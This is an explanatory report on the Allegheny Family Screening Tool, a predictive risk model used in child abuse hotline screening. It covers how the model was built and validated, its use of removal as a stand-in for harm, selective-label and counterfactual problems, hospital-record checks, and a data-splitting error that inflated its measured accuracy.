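# Risk-scoring tools in child welfare screening: how they were validated and how they handle unusual cases

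## How a report to a child abuse hotline receives a risk score

A child abuse hotline takes calls from teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours who suspect that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. For many of those calls, the agency can choose whether to send an investigator to the family or close the matter without a visit. Some agencies now give the staff who make that choice a score from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses existing government records to estimate how likely a stated outcome is for a child. These decisions affect many families. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reports that about a third of American children come into contact with the child protection system before they turn 18.

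Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, was the first place to automate such a model for child protection staff. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has been in use since August 2016. The county asked for proposals in 2014, received 15, and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. Both have since published research on the tool, including the paper just named, which discloses their connection to it.

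### One call, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a teacher calls the hotline about two brothers, aged five and nine, who keep arriving at school hungry and in unwashed clothes. The teacher adds that their mother smelled of alcohol at pick-up.

State staff first assign the report to one of two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) reports allege abuse as Pennsylvania statute defines it, including physical and sexual abuse, and the county must investigate every one. General Protective Services (GPS) reports allege that a child is at risk of harm, mostly through neglect, and include reports of truancy and parental drug use. The county may investigate a GPS report or dismiss it. The teacher's report is a GPS report. In 2017 the hotline received 15,768 reports, of which 11,751 were GPS, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions*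 (2019). The software also scores CPS reports, as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, but nobody uses those scores to make decisions because the county has to investigate those reports anyway.

A county call screener then checks the details with the teacher and against official data, adds everyone else in the household, and looks up each name in the Data Warehouse, which links records from the county's agencies. The matching is imperfect, so if the mother has a second identity number that the software fails to connect to the first, the score omits any records under the second number.

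Once the names are in place, the screener clicks once and the AFST returns a score from 1 to 20. Staff must run it before they make their decision. Every child in the household gets a score, whether or not the caller named that child as a victim, but the screen shows only the highest. Some reports get no score because the warehouse holds nothing beyond age, sex and address for anyone involved, as was the case for about 10 percent of incoming reports in April 2017.

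The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides by weighing the score and what the teacher said. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. In April 2019 the hotline had 23 screener positions, with as few as four people on duty on a weekend evening.

If the supervisor screens the report out, no investigation follows. If she screens it in, the file goes to an investigator in a regional office, who never sees the score. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law gives the investigator 60 days to finish. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can mean monitoring or voluntary or mandatory services. A judge can order a child's removal at any point during or after the investigation.

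Most reports do not get that far. Under the first version of the tool, supervisors screened in about 41 percent of GPS reports for investigation. The county opened a case after 39 percent of those investigations, and about 9 percent of the investigations led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. Out of 100 calls like the teacher's, roughly 41 led to an investigation, 16 to an open case and 4 to a removal within that time.

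### How past cases become a score

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) give the fullest public account of how the model was built, covering version 2, in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They extracted 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one report. They kept the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in, although the finished tool also scores children whom staff go on to screen out. They then looked up whether each child had been removed from home within two years. This was the target outcome, meaning the recorded event that the model learns to predict.

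Each record has 451 input fields. Some describe the report, such as the type of allegation, the number of children, and whether the call came in the morning. Others describe the family's history, such as how many reports named the child in the past year, how many months a parent spent in the county jail, the mother's age when the child was born, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. Race is not an input, though the county acknowledges that some of the fields correlate with it.

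The developers used 32,224 of the records to fit the model and held back 13,577 to test it. Fitting means finding a weight for each field. In the standard form for a yes-or-no outcome, the computer multiplies each field x by its weight b and adds up the results:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

It then turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The fitting procedure searches for the weights that produce probabilities closest to what happened to the children in the training records. Version 2 uses a variant called LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty reduces a field's weight to exactly zero if the field does little to improve the match. Of the 451 fields, 126 kept a nonzero weight. The county published the list of these fields but gives out their weights only on request.

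When the data for a field are missing, the field gets a value of zero, just as it would if the records showed that nothing had happened. Many groups of fields include a separate marker for missing data, which the model can weight, but a family new to the county can still resemble a family with a clean history.

The last step replaces the predicted probability with a rank. The developers sorted the child records by probability and divided them into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means the top 5 percent and a score of 16 means between the 75th and 80th percentiles. A 16 therefore doesn't mean an 80 percent probability, or twice the risk of an 8. About 55 percent of the test records with a score of 20 ended in removal within two years, but the screener can't tell that from the display.

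### Versions, records and defaults

Version 1, from August 2016, contained two models, one for removal and one for a repeat report after a screen-out, and showed whichever score was higher. The developers dropped the repeat-report model in version 2, partly because a high score on it could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept phoning. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, date the switch to 29 November 2018. Version 2 drew on five kinds of record:

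- child welfare
- the county jail
- juvenile probation
- behavioural health services
- birth certificates

Public benefit records, which version 1 had used, were removed because the incoming data no longer matched the data used to build the model. Most of the behavioural health fields were also removed after the coding of diagnoses changed.

On 23 July 2019 the county launched a re-estimated model with new weights and what Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe only as "new data elements". A research summary that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services issued in April 2024 labels the scores from July 2019 onward V3. V3 is the best guess for the version in use in 2026, but this is hard to confirm. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as in use but gives no version number, and the page that collects its technical documents describes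 only versions 1 and 2. The current web page also describes the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years", whereas the methodology documents refer to removal. Less public information is available about V3's inputs than about those of the model it replaced.

The defaults attached to the score are better documented. The table below shows how they have worked since 26 October 2019. Its last column gives Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's unadjusted figures for the share of children in GPS reports whom staff actually screened in from late October 2019 on.

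| What the screener sees | Condition | Default | Screened in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-Risk Protocol", no number | Score 18–20 and a child aged 16 or under | Screen in | 82% |
| Number in the High band | 15–20, no protocol | None | 53% |
| Number in the Medium band | 10–14, no protocol | None | 40% |
| Number in the Low band | 1–9, no protocol | None | 27% |
| "Low-Risk Protocol", no number | Score 1–12 and every child aged 7 or over | Screen out | 19% |

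A supervisor can override either default, but overriding the high-risk one requires a written justification. Until October 2019, the low-risk protocol was much narrower and applied only when the score was 10 or less and no child was under 12. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince give the age limit for the high-risk rule as 16 or under, while the county's 2024 summary gives it as "younger than 16", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a household whose only child is 16.

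The two brothers' highest score, 16, has no automatic effect. The low-risk protocol can't apply, however low their scores, because one of them is five. If the nine-year-old had scored 18, the screen would have hidden the number and the form would have defaulted to an investigation of the whole household. One child with a high enough score is enough to label the whole report high-risk. This helps explain why about 24 percent of reports got that label in the version 2 tests, although the top three scores cover, by construction, 15 percent of child records.

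### Manual checklists

Many agencies without a predictive risk model still use a risk score. The most common source is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of checklists that workers fill in by hand. By Allegheny County's 2024 count, about two thirds of states use a version of the SDM risk tool, and most other states have their own checklist. Allegheny used neither before 2016. Its screeners were supposed to read the warehouse records and use their judgment.

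A checklist depends on what a worker has seen, heard and chosen to enter, while the AFST uses databases that other offices filled for other purposes and requires no typing beyond the report itself. The county argues that checklists must be short, that some items are subjective, that workers make mistakes on them, and that hardly anyone has tested them locally. It cites a California study, with Putnam-Hornstein as lead author, in which 74.9 percent of the children whom a predictive model ranked in the riskiest 7 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that SDM rated riskiest. The gap is wide, but the comparison comes from a developer of such models and counts foster care placements, the kind of event an AFST-style model exists to predict. A worker using a checklist can also enter something that happened that morning, before any database holds it,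 and the comparison does not measure this advantage.

### Counting the errors

Some statistical terms are unavoidable from here on, and the version 2 test gives real numbers to attach them to. Vaithianathan and colleagues applied the high-risk rule to the reports they had held back. It flagged 23.8 percent of them. Of the flagged reports, 47.6 percent ended in a child's removal within two years, and these made up 53.7 percent of all the reports that ended that way. (The running text of the same document gives slightly different figures: 25, 43 and 55 percent.) Scaled to 1,000 reports, that comes to:

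| | Removal within two years | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

The 125 false positives are reports that the rule flagged but that did not lead to a removal. The 98 false negatives are removals that the rule did not flag. Slightly more than half of the flags were therefore wrong, and the rule missed almost half of the removals. These errors are measured only against removal, so a child who suffered serious harm but stayed at home is counted in the "no removal" column.

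The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 211 in 1,000, or 21 percent. Counted by child instead of by report, it is closer to 18 percent, because siblings are not always removed together. Both figures cover only families that staff had already chosen to investigate. Removal is rarer among all reported families, which makes a flag much less likely to be correct. Suppose the same rule caught the same 53.7 percent of removals and wrongly flagged the same 16 percent of other reports, but only 50 reports in 1,000 ended in removal. It would flag about 27 of those 50 and about 150 of the rest, so only 15 percent of its flags would be right, even though the model would be no worse at telling the two groups apart.

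The AUC (area under the curve) is one of two further measures that do not depend on the threshold an agency sets for a flag. It is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the target outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The developers reported an AUC of 0.76 for version 2, which means that about three times in four, a randomly chosen child who was later removed had a higher score than one who was not.

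The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged, even though the predictions would then be badly off. Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 children a 30 percent chance of removal, about 60 of them should be removed. AFST users see a rank, so calibration matters to them indirectly, because it affects whether a score of 20 this year still corresponds to the same removal rate as a 20 in the records from 2010 to 2014.

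### How many agencies use such models

Nobody appears to keep an authoritative list of the agencies that use these tools. In April 2024 Allegheny County named Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) as places with similar systems. The most recent tally, in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* (about December 2025), is "only a handful" of state and local agencies, including Colorado, Oregon, Los Angeles County and New York City. That month the federal Administration for Children and Families, which wants more states to adopt the models, met with 21 state and local agencies. Of the states represented, only California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties that used one. Idaho planned to start a pilot in January 2026 and extend it statewide in March.

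Even these small numbers are uncertain. Rittenhouse and colleagues noted in June 2023 that Oregon's human services department had halted its algorithm over concerns about Black families, yet Oregon is on both of StateScoop's lists two and a half years later. The lists also mix different uses. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, researchers tested a model that flags high-risk families for supervisors when the agency is already managing their cases, rather than one that helps decide whether to investigate a new report.

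## What the score predicts and how that differs from harm to a child

Allegheny County uses both "harm" and "removal" to describe what the AFST score predicts. Removal is a step that an agency and a judge take because of what they believe about a child's home, which is different from harm to the child. How well removal can stand in for harm is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures.

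In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) propose questions for an agency to answer before it builds a model. The agency describes the decision it wants help with, then writes down what it would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. For a child abuse hotline, their example is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then compares that question with the outcomes in its own records. It considers for which families the two would differ, and whether its own decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it. Later questions cover whether the input fields have a plausible causal link to harm and whether the families in the data resemble those the agency will score.

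### Why the developers chose removal

The developers of the AFST faced the same problem. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), the methodology document for version 1, distinguishes "latent" risk, the chance of future harm if nobody steps in, from the events that appear in the records. Measuring latent risk directly would have required a group of reported children whom everyone then left alone for two years. No such group exists, because staff had investigated about half of the children in the data, so the developers had to use a recorded event in place of latent risk.

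Deaths and critical injuries are the least ambiguous events, but there were too few to build a model or conclude much about the screeners. Twenty-one children died or suffered critical injuries from maltreatment more than 50 days after a report made between April 2010 and February 2015. Staff had screened out 10 of those 21 reports, or 48 percent, close to the 52 percent of all GPS reports that they screened out. The developers could calculate a removal score for 18 of the 21, and half of those scored 15 or higher.

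Another possible outcome to predict was substantiation, an investigator's finding that abuse or neglect took place, but it has no very meaningful definition for GPS reports. That left two outcomes, a new report after a screen-out and a removal after a screen-in, and version 1 had a model to predict each.

The new report, or re-referral, has the advantage that the hotline records it for every child, whether or not anyone investigated the first report. But it requires only another phone call, and callers reported about half of all the children again within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the re-referral model lacked face validity, meaning that its output did not look like a measure of serious abuse or neglect. In the version 2 document, Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the model besides the custody disputes. Black children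 are more overrepresented at the reporting stage than at any later one, so a model that predicts future reports carries that imbalance into its scores. Screening staff found the high-scoring cases less convincing as candidates for investigation. And when the developers compared the scores with hospital injuries, the re-referral scores added nothing to the removal scores.

Coston and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper that face validity is necessary for a measure to be valid, but not sufficient. Removal easily has face validity as a measure of harm, since it requires serious concern about a child's safety. It is harder to determine what else influences the decision to remove a child.

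### Harm and agency behaviour in one number

The argument against treating the score as a measure of harm runs as follows:

1. Most harm to children happens in private, and no database records it reliably.
2. Removal always leaves a record, so a model can predict it.
3. Removal depends partly on harm and partly on what the agency notices and how it responds.
4. A score that predicts removal therefore mixes the risk of harm with the likely behaviour of the agency.

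The developers accept the first two premises and much of the third. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that true maltreatment rates are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine, and they call it a valid concern that the model may predict the "system response" instead of the underlying risk.

The mixture is easy to write down:

P(removal) = P(harm) × P(removal | harm) + P(no harm) × P(removal | no harm)

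The vertical bar means "given". Take two hypothetical groups of 1,000 children, each with 200 who suffer serious harm. In the first group, the agency removes half of the harmed children and 5 percent of the others, 140 removals in all. The agency watches the second group more closely and removes 70 percent of the harmed children and 10 percent of the others, 220 in all. A model that predicted removal perfectly would rate the second group more than one and a half times as risky as the first, although the amount of harm is the same in both.

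Some evidence suggests that the agency's decisions about removal change over time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that removal rates after an investigation fell in every risk group after the county adopted the tool and changed related policies. The department attributes the fall to better screening decisions. Removals after CPS reports, which are screened without the score, fell by less, and chance could easily explain that drop. Removal counts alone can't show whether the children in each group became safer, the mix of families changed, or caseworkers and judges became more reluctant to remove a child.

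The score may still be related to harm. If an agency removes harmed children far more often than other children, removal will track harm reasonably well. But the score's accuracy in predicting removal does not measure how well it tracks harm.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A second problem comes from the way the developers obtained their outcomes. The result of an investigation exists only for families whom staff chose to investigate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a label being the recorded outcome attached to each case. The version 1 document gives the size of the two groups:

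| | Screened in | Screened out |
|---|---|---|
| GPS referrals, April 2010 to May 2016 | 55,513 | 60,923 |
| Removed within two years | 13% | 5% |
| Reported again within two years | 45% | 53% |
| Result of investigating this report | Recorded | Does not exist |

The percentages come from a shorter period, March 2010 to April 2014. The document describes the first row as a count of referrals, but the total comes to about 19,000 a year, far more than the 11,751 GPS reports in 2017, so the row probably counts each child separately.

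When staff screen out a report, the child can enter foster care only if a later report leads to an investigation. The 5 percent figure may therefore be low because call screeners were good at recognising safer families, or because nobody investigated the reports they screened out. The 13 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Vaithianathan and colleagues point out that if investigations prevent harm, removals should be rarer among screened-in children than among screened-out children. If many removals are inevitable, a high rate among screened-in children is instead a sign that staff chose the right families.

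The developers fitted and tested version 2 only on screened-in children, although it scores everyone. Coston and colleagues (2022) call this practice common but potentially invalid, because it treats a selected group as if it represented the whole.

The selection can distort a score. Suppose screeners investigate families with a jail record only when the caller describes something alarming. Among the investigated families, a jail record is then associated with alarming calls and frequent removals, so the fitting procedure gives it a large weight. The model later applies that weight to a father who has the same record but faces a trivial complaint. Version 2 includes the type of allegation, which should correct some of this distortion, but not the details the screener heard on the phone.

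Past attention from the agency can also affect later scores. The model's inputs include the number of earlier reports about a family. If that input has a positive weight, each report raises the score that the next call produces, and a higher score makes an investigation more likely. Only an investigation can lead to a removal, and any removal enters the data when the county next re-estimates the model. Two families with identical homes can therefore receive increasingly different scores if one lives among people who call the hotline more readily.

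The county has broken the loop at one point by hiding the score from investigators, so a high score can't directly influence the decision to remove a child. Earlier reports are also informative, since a child reported by five people may have been in danger five times. It is unclear how much of the count reflects danger and how much reflects attention. The strength of the loop depends on how heavily the score weights this count, and the county has not published that weight.

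### Estimating the risk if nobody investigates

Investigations also change what happens to families, which complicates any test of accuracy. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, illustrate this with a school exam. Suppose a teacher wants to know which pupils will fail without a tutor, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. A model that predicts this perfectly will look wrong whenever it predicts failure for a tutored pupil, because the records will show a pass.

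The counterfactual approach treats each report as having two potential outcomes, Y⁰ if staff screen it out and Y¹ if they screen it in. The records contain only one of the two. Let X be everything in a family's records. A standard model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome for families with those records under whatever mix of decisions staff made in the past. A counterfactual model estimates E[Y⁰ | X], the average outcome for the same families if nobody investigates.

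Three assumptions make the second quantity measurable:

- Investigating one family doesn't change the outcome for another.
- Every type of case has some chance of a screen-out.
- The data include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the later outcome.

Under these assumptions, E[Y⁰ | X] equals the average outcome among screened-out families with the same records, so an analyst can fit the model to those families alone. The last assumption is the most doubtful because nobody can test it, and it fails if a screener reacts to something in the caller's account that isn't recorded in the data. Coston and colleagues consider it reasonable here because their data contain most of what screeners use, including the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger.

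The AFST's developers fitted version 2 to screened-in reports, so the closest description of its score in this notation is E[Y¹ | X], with removal as the outcome. The score estimates how likely a judge is to remove the child if the agency investigates. If a visit and some practical help would resolve a family's serious trouble, its risk is high without an investigation but its risk of removal after one is low. The family could therefore get a low score even though it has a great deal to gain from a visit. The abandoned re-referral model, which predicted new reports after a screen-out, was closer in form to the counterfactual model.

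To check a counterfactual model against all families, including those that staff did investigate, Coston and colleagues use what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate. For the overall risk without investigation, it is the average over all cases of

(1 − T) / (1 − π) × (Y − s) + s

Here T is 1 if staff screened the case in and 0 if they screened it out, π is the estimated chance that they would screen in such a case, s is the predicted risk without an investigation, and Y is the recorded outcome. For an investigated family, the first term is zero, so the formula gives the prediction s. For a screened-out family, the formula adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar families that staff investigated. If staff screen in 75 percent of such cases, the error is multiplied by four. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is sound if either π or s comes from a correct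 model.

The researchers first tested the method on 100,000 simulated cases where they knew both potential outcomes, and it came closest to the truth. They then applied it to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, each with over 1,000 fields of data. The outcome was a new report within six months. They could not use removal because it is observed only after an investigation, so it provides no information about Y⁰, the outcome without an investigation.

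The counterfactual model was better by the doubly robust estimate, although the standard model looked better against the recorded outcomes. The doubly robust estimate also indicated that the standard model underestimated the risk in families that staff had investigated. The models were also checked on children whom the agency later removed. If half of all calls were screened in, the standard model would have screened in just over 50 percent of these cases, compared with 73 percent for the counterfactual model. The standard model ranked removals slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the counterfactual model.

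The missed removals come from a research model that predicts new reports, and the AFST's own error rate may be quite different. The remedy also has a drawback, since it relies on re-referral, which the county rejected as too far from serious harm. Removal is more closely tied to danger than re-referral, which is a weak indicator of it, but removal can be observed only for some children. Counterfactual estimation accounts for the effect of the investigation but does not resolve which proxy to use.

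### The developers' reply from hospital records

Critics charged that the developers were predicting the child protection system's behaviour, so the developers looked for harm recorded outside that system. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (*JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020), Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked child protection records to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. A hospital records an injury whether or not a call screener sent anyone to the home, so this test largely avoids the selective labels problem.

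The study covered 47,305 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016. The researchers matched two sets of records probabilistically, since the records had no common identifier, and counted the children's emergency visits and inpatient stays between 2002 and 2015. They compared children in the top 5 percent of risk scores with children in the bottom half. The table gives the number of children per 100 with each type of encounter, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

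| Type of hospital encounter | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 (13.1–15.9) | 4.9 (4.7–5.2) |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 (1.5–2.6) | 0.2 (0.2–0.3) |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 (0.6–1.4) | 0.1 (0.1–0.1) |

High-scoring children were about three times as likely to have an injury encounter of any kind and roughly ten times as likely to have one for abuse. To check whether the score tracked hospital use in general, the researchers used cancer as a placebo and found no association. They concluded that removal is a "reasonable proxy for child harm".

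This is the best evidence that the score contains information about harm. A tenfold difference in abuse injuries would be hard to explain if the model reflected only caseworkers' habits. Still, about 98 of every 100 children in the top band had no hospital encounter for abuse, so the result supports ranking large groups much more than judging one family.

The version 2 document contains an analysis of the same linked data that is less favorable to the tool. It compares reports that met the high-risk rule with all other reports, a much less extreme contrast than comparing the top 5 percent with the bottom half. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

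| Encounter after the report | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The placebo test failed for non-Black children, because the odds ratio for cancer was slightly higher than the one for abuse injuries and its confidence interval (1.16 to 2.43) excluded 1. Vaithianathan and colleagues report no strong correlation between cancer and the scores, which is fair for all children together, where the ratio was 1.23 and the interval included 1. Cancer is rare in children, so the result for one group may be due to chance. Some of the link between scores and injuries may also reflect which families use this hospital.

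The scores tracked injury less closely among Black children. Vaithianathan and colleagues' summary of the hospital study describes the tool as particularly sensitive to risk to White children and suggests that the child welfare system may be under-protecting these children. The same pattern would appear if high scores among Black children were due more to past contact with agencies and less to danger at home, and odds ratios can't distinguish between the two explanations.

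Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* that the agency would probably intervene once it considered a family high risk, which could change the number of later hospital visits. The objection is sound, but it doesn't clearly favour either side, because services that made children safer would shrink the difference between the bands, while a caseworker who insisted on medical appointments would enlarge it.

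Similar studies elsewhere agree with the main result. In San Diego County, Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports a relationship between risk level and maltreatment injuries, but none with medical encounters unrelated to maltreatment. An earlier New Zealand study used a model that scored children at birth for the risk of substantiated maltreatment. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, half of the children later admitted to hospital with maltreatment injuries had scored in the top 10 percent. Neither study is fully independent of the AFST team, because two team members worked on the New Zealand study and the San Diego project involved the Children's Data Network, Putnam-Hornstein's research centre.

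### What hospital records leave out about neglect

Most reports that the AFST helps screen allege neglect, which often leaves no injury. A child who goes hungry, misses school or spends evenings alone may never visit an emergency department. Even among infants with a medical diagnosis of maltreatment, 70 percent had no documented injury beforehand, according to *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*. A tool could rank children well by their risk of injury but poorly by their risk of neglect, and the hospital study would not reveal the difference.

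The broadest category in the study, injury from any cause, has the opposite weakness because it includes many injuries that maltreatment didn't cause. In *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012) examined 260,294 hospital admissions in England of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury. Only 3.2 percent had a maltreatment-related code. Doctors surely miss some cases, and an accident can result from poor supervision, but most injuries are poor evidence of what a parent did. Medical billing records alone are no better. In *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a model built from such records identified 98.5 percent of abuse and neglect cases but correctly ruled out fewer than one in ten of the other children.

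Caseworkers' written notes might come closer to capturing neglect, since they describe what someone saw in the home. Moon and colleagues tested this with 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest. These families were well past the hotline stage and were receiving services meant to return children to their parents. The researchers had two standard assessments, a questionnaire on parents' attitudes to raising children and a caseworker's rating of how the family functions. They used software to sort the words of the case notes into 19 topics, then trained 14 models to predict whether each family would be reunified. More than 80 percent of the families were reunified.

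The models were tested on very small groups of families. The best model based on assessments alone was right 86.4 percent of the time, the same as a model that predicted reunification for every family. It identified only 1 of the 6 families in its test group that were not reunified (16.7 percent). The best model based on the notes identified 5 of 14 such families (35.7 percent) but made more mistakes about the others. Combining notes with assessments brought no improvement.

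Moon and colleagues go further than their data support when they use their findings to question the construct validity of tools such as the AFST and to argue for moving away from prediction in child welfare. They did not test the AFST, which draws on different records and predicts a different event at a much earlier stage. The notes are more informative than the models. Many of them describe the agency's own work, such as driving children to visits, helping with consent forms and arranging delivery of a stove and a fridge. That help may affect whether a child goes home, and it depends on the agency as well as the parents. Reunification is also a decision by caseworkers and a court, so even a model that predicted it perfectly would not show which children were safe.

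## How accuracy was measured before the tools were used

Developers test a predictive risk model on old reports with known outcomes before an agency uses it. The test costs little, and a wrong score does not affect any family. All published AUCs for the AFST come from such tests.

### Testing a model on old reports

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect reports old enough to show whether the target outcome happened.
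2. Divide the records at random, often with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing.
3. Fit the model's weights on the training records.
4. Score the test records without letting the model use their outcomes.
5. Compare the scores with the outcomes by calculating the AUC and the outcome rate in each score band.

Developers hold some records back from training because a model with hundreds of fields will partly fit coincidences, a problem known as overfitting. If several families in the training records happened to include an elderly relative and also had their children removed, the model may give weight to the relative's age. That coincidence is unlikely to recur in the test records, so accuracy on those records is a fairer guide to how the model will perform on new cases.

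For version 1, the developers started with 76,964 child records from April 2010 to April 2014 and more than 800 candidate fields, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They chose among the fields by t-ratio, a field's estimated weight divided by its standard error. A t-ratio near zero means the weight could easily be due to chance. They dropped fields below 1.6, refitted the model on 50 random samples and then dropped fields below 2.2. They admit these cut-offs were "rather arbitrary". This left 71 fields for predicting removal.

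They split the records 70/30 only after that, then fit the final weights. They used probit regression, which is similar to logistic regression but uses the normal curve to convert the weighted sum into a probability. On 13,031 test records of screened-in children, the AUC was 0.76 (95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 0.77).

The same document gives outcome rates by band:

| Band | Share of reports | Removal within two years | Already screened in by staff |
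|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 24% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 36% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 49% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 75% |

Removal was about 12 times as common in the top band as in the bottom one, yet more than three quarters of cases in the top band did not end in removal. The table covers the whole sample, including the records the developers used to fit the model, so it probably overstates the tool's accuracy.

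### Siblings on both sides of the split

The 0.76 figure was too high. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include members of the AFST team, disclosed two mistakes. The developers had split the data record by record, which put some children in both the training and the test data through different reports and separated siblings who appeared on the same report.

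Suppose the old data had included the two hungry brothers from the teacher's call, with the nine-year-old in the training set and the five-year-old in the test set. Their records would have been nearly identical, with the same mother, the same earlier reports and the same months of jail or probation in the household. If a judge had removed both boys, a model trained on the older brother's outcome could have predicted the younger one's correctly by matching their family details, which would not help it with a new family. Chouldechova and colleagues consider siblings split between the two sets the main source of the inflated accuracy.

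The developers also made the mistake of choosing the 71 fields using all the records before splitting the data, so the test records had already influenced the model. If 800 fields had no connection to removal, about 22 would still pass a single t-ratio test at 2.2 by chance. Fields that pass by chance when the test records are included will also look useful in the test.

To correct both mistakes, the team divided 46,503 screened-in records into 32,086 for training and 14,417 for testing, with no child or report in both sets. They then repeated the field selection using only the training records. The resulting copy of version 1 had an AUC of 0.74.

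The correction lowered the measured accuracy of a rival model, a random forest, far more. A random forest combines the results of hundreds of decision trees that sort records through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees can isolate very small groups of records, which makes them good at picking out records from the same family. In the 2017 document, the random forest had an AUC of 0.88 and caught 77 percent of removals when it flagged the riskiest quarter of records. The developers recommended adding it to the tool as a separate flag. After the correction, its AUC was 0.77 and it caught 58 percent.

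Chouldechova and colleagues write that finding the errors earlier would not have changed whether or how the county deployed the AFST. That is believable for version 1, whose AUC fell by only about 0.02 after correction, but the case for the random forest depended heavily on the faulty split.

Later accounts of the correction differ. In the version 2 document, Vaithianathan and colleagues mention the siblings but not the field selection, and they say that no individual child appeared in both sets, which contradicts the 2018 paper. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites the 2018 paper in its FAQ and gives the corrected AUC as 70 percent. In that paper, 0.70 is the AUC of a logistic regression using all the variables, and the copy of the AFST has an AUC of 0.74. The county may have taken its figure from the wrong row.

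### Accuracy by version

| | Version 1, first estimate | Version 1, corrected copy | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from | April 2010 to April 2014 | April 2010 to July 2014 | April 2010 to July 2014 |
| Model | Probit, 71 fields | Logistic regression, fields chosen again | LASSO, 126 fields |
| Test records | 13,031 | 14,417 | 13,577 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Removals caught | 58% | 54% | 53.7% |
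| Basis for the flag | Riskiest 25% of child records | Riskiest 25% of child records | High-risk protocol, 23.8% of reports |

The tool's sensitivity is the share of removals it catches. The 58 percent figure comes from a rebuild exercise in early 2017, which used slightly newer data than the original AUC calculation. The corrected figure of 54 percent assumes a threshold of 16, which the team planned to adopt, but version 2 kept the threshold at 18. At 18, the version 1 copy would have flagged fewer children and caught fewer removals.

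For version 2, the developers kept all the children on a report on the same side of the split. They compared four kinds of model. LASSO, the random forest and XGBoost, another method built from decision trees, each scored 0.76. Ordinary logistic regression scored only 0.64, probably because it had no safeguard against overfitting the 451 fields. The developers chose LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to install and debug than a thousand linked trees.

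LASSO performs better than the logistic regression in the original tool, as the county's FAQ says, but the gain over the corrected copy is about 0.02. The two versions also used different inputs and test records, so the choice of method may not account for all of the gain.

Version 2's low-risk flag also made errors. The narrow rule tested in 2019 flagged 4.1 percent of reports as low-risk, and 7.6 percent of those ended in a removal. This error rate does not apply to the wider rule that replaced the narrow one in October 2019.

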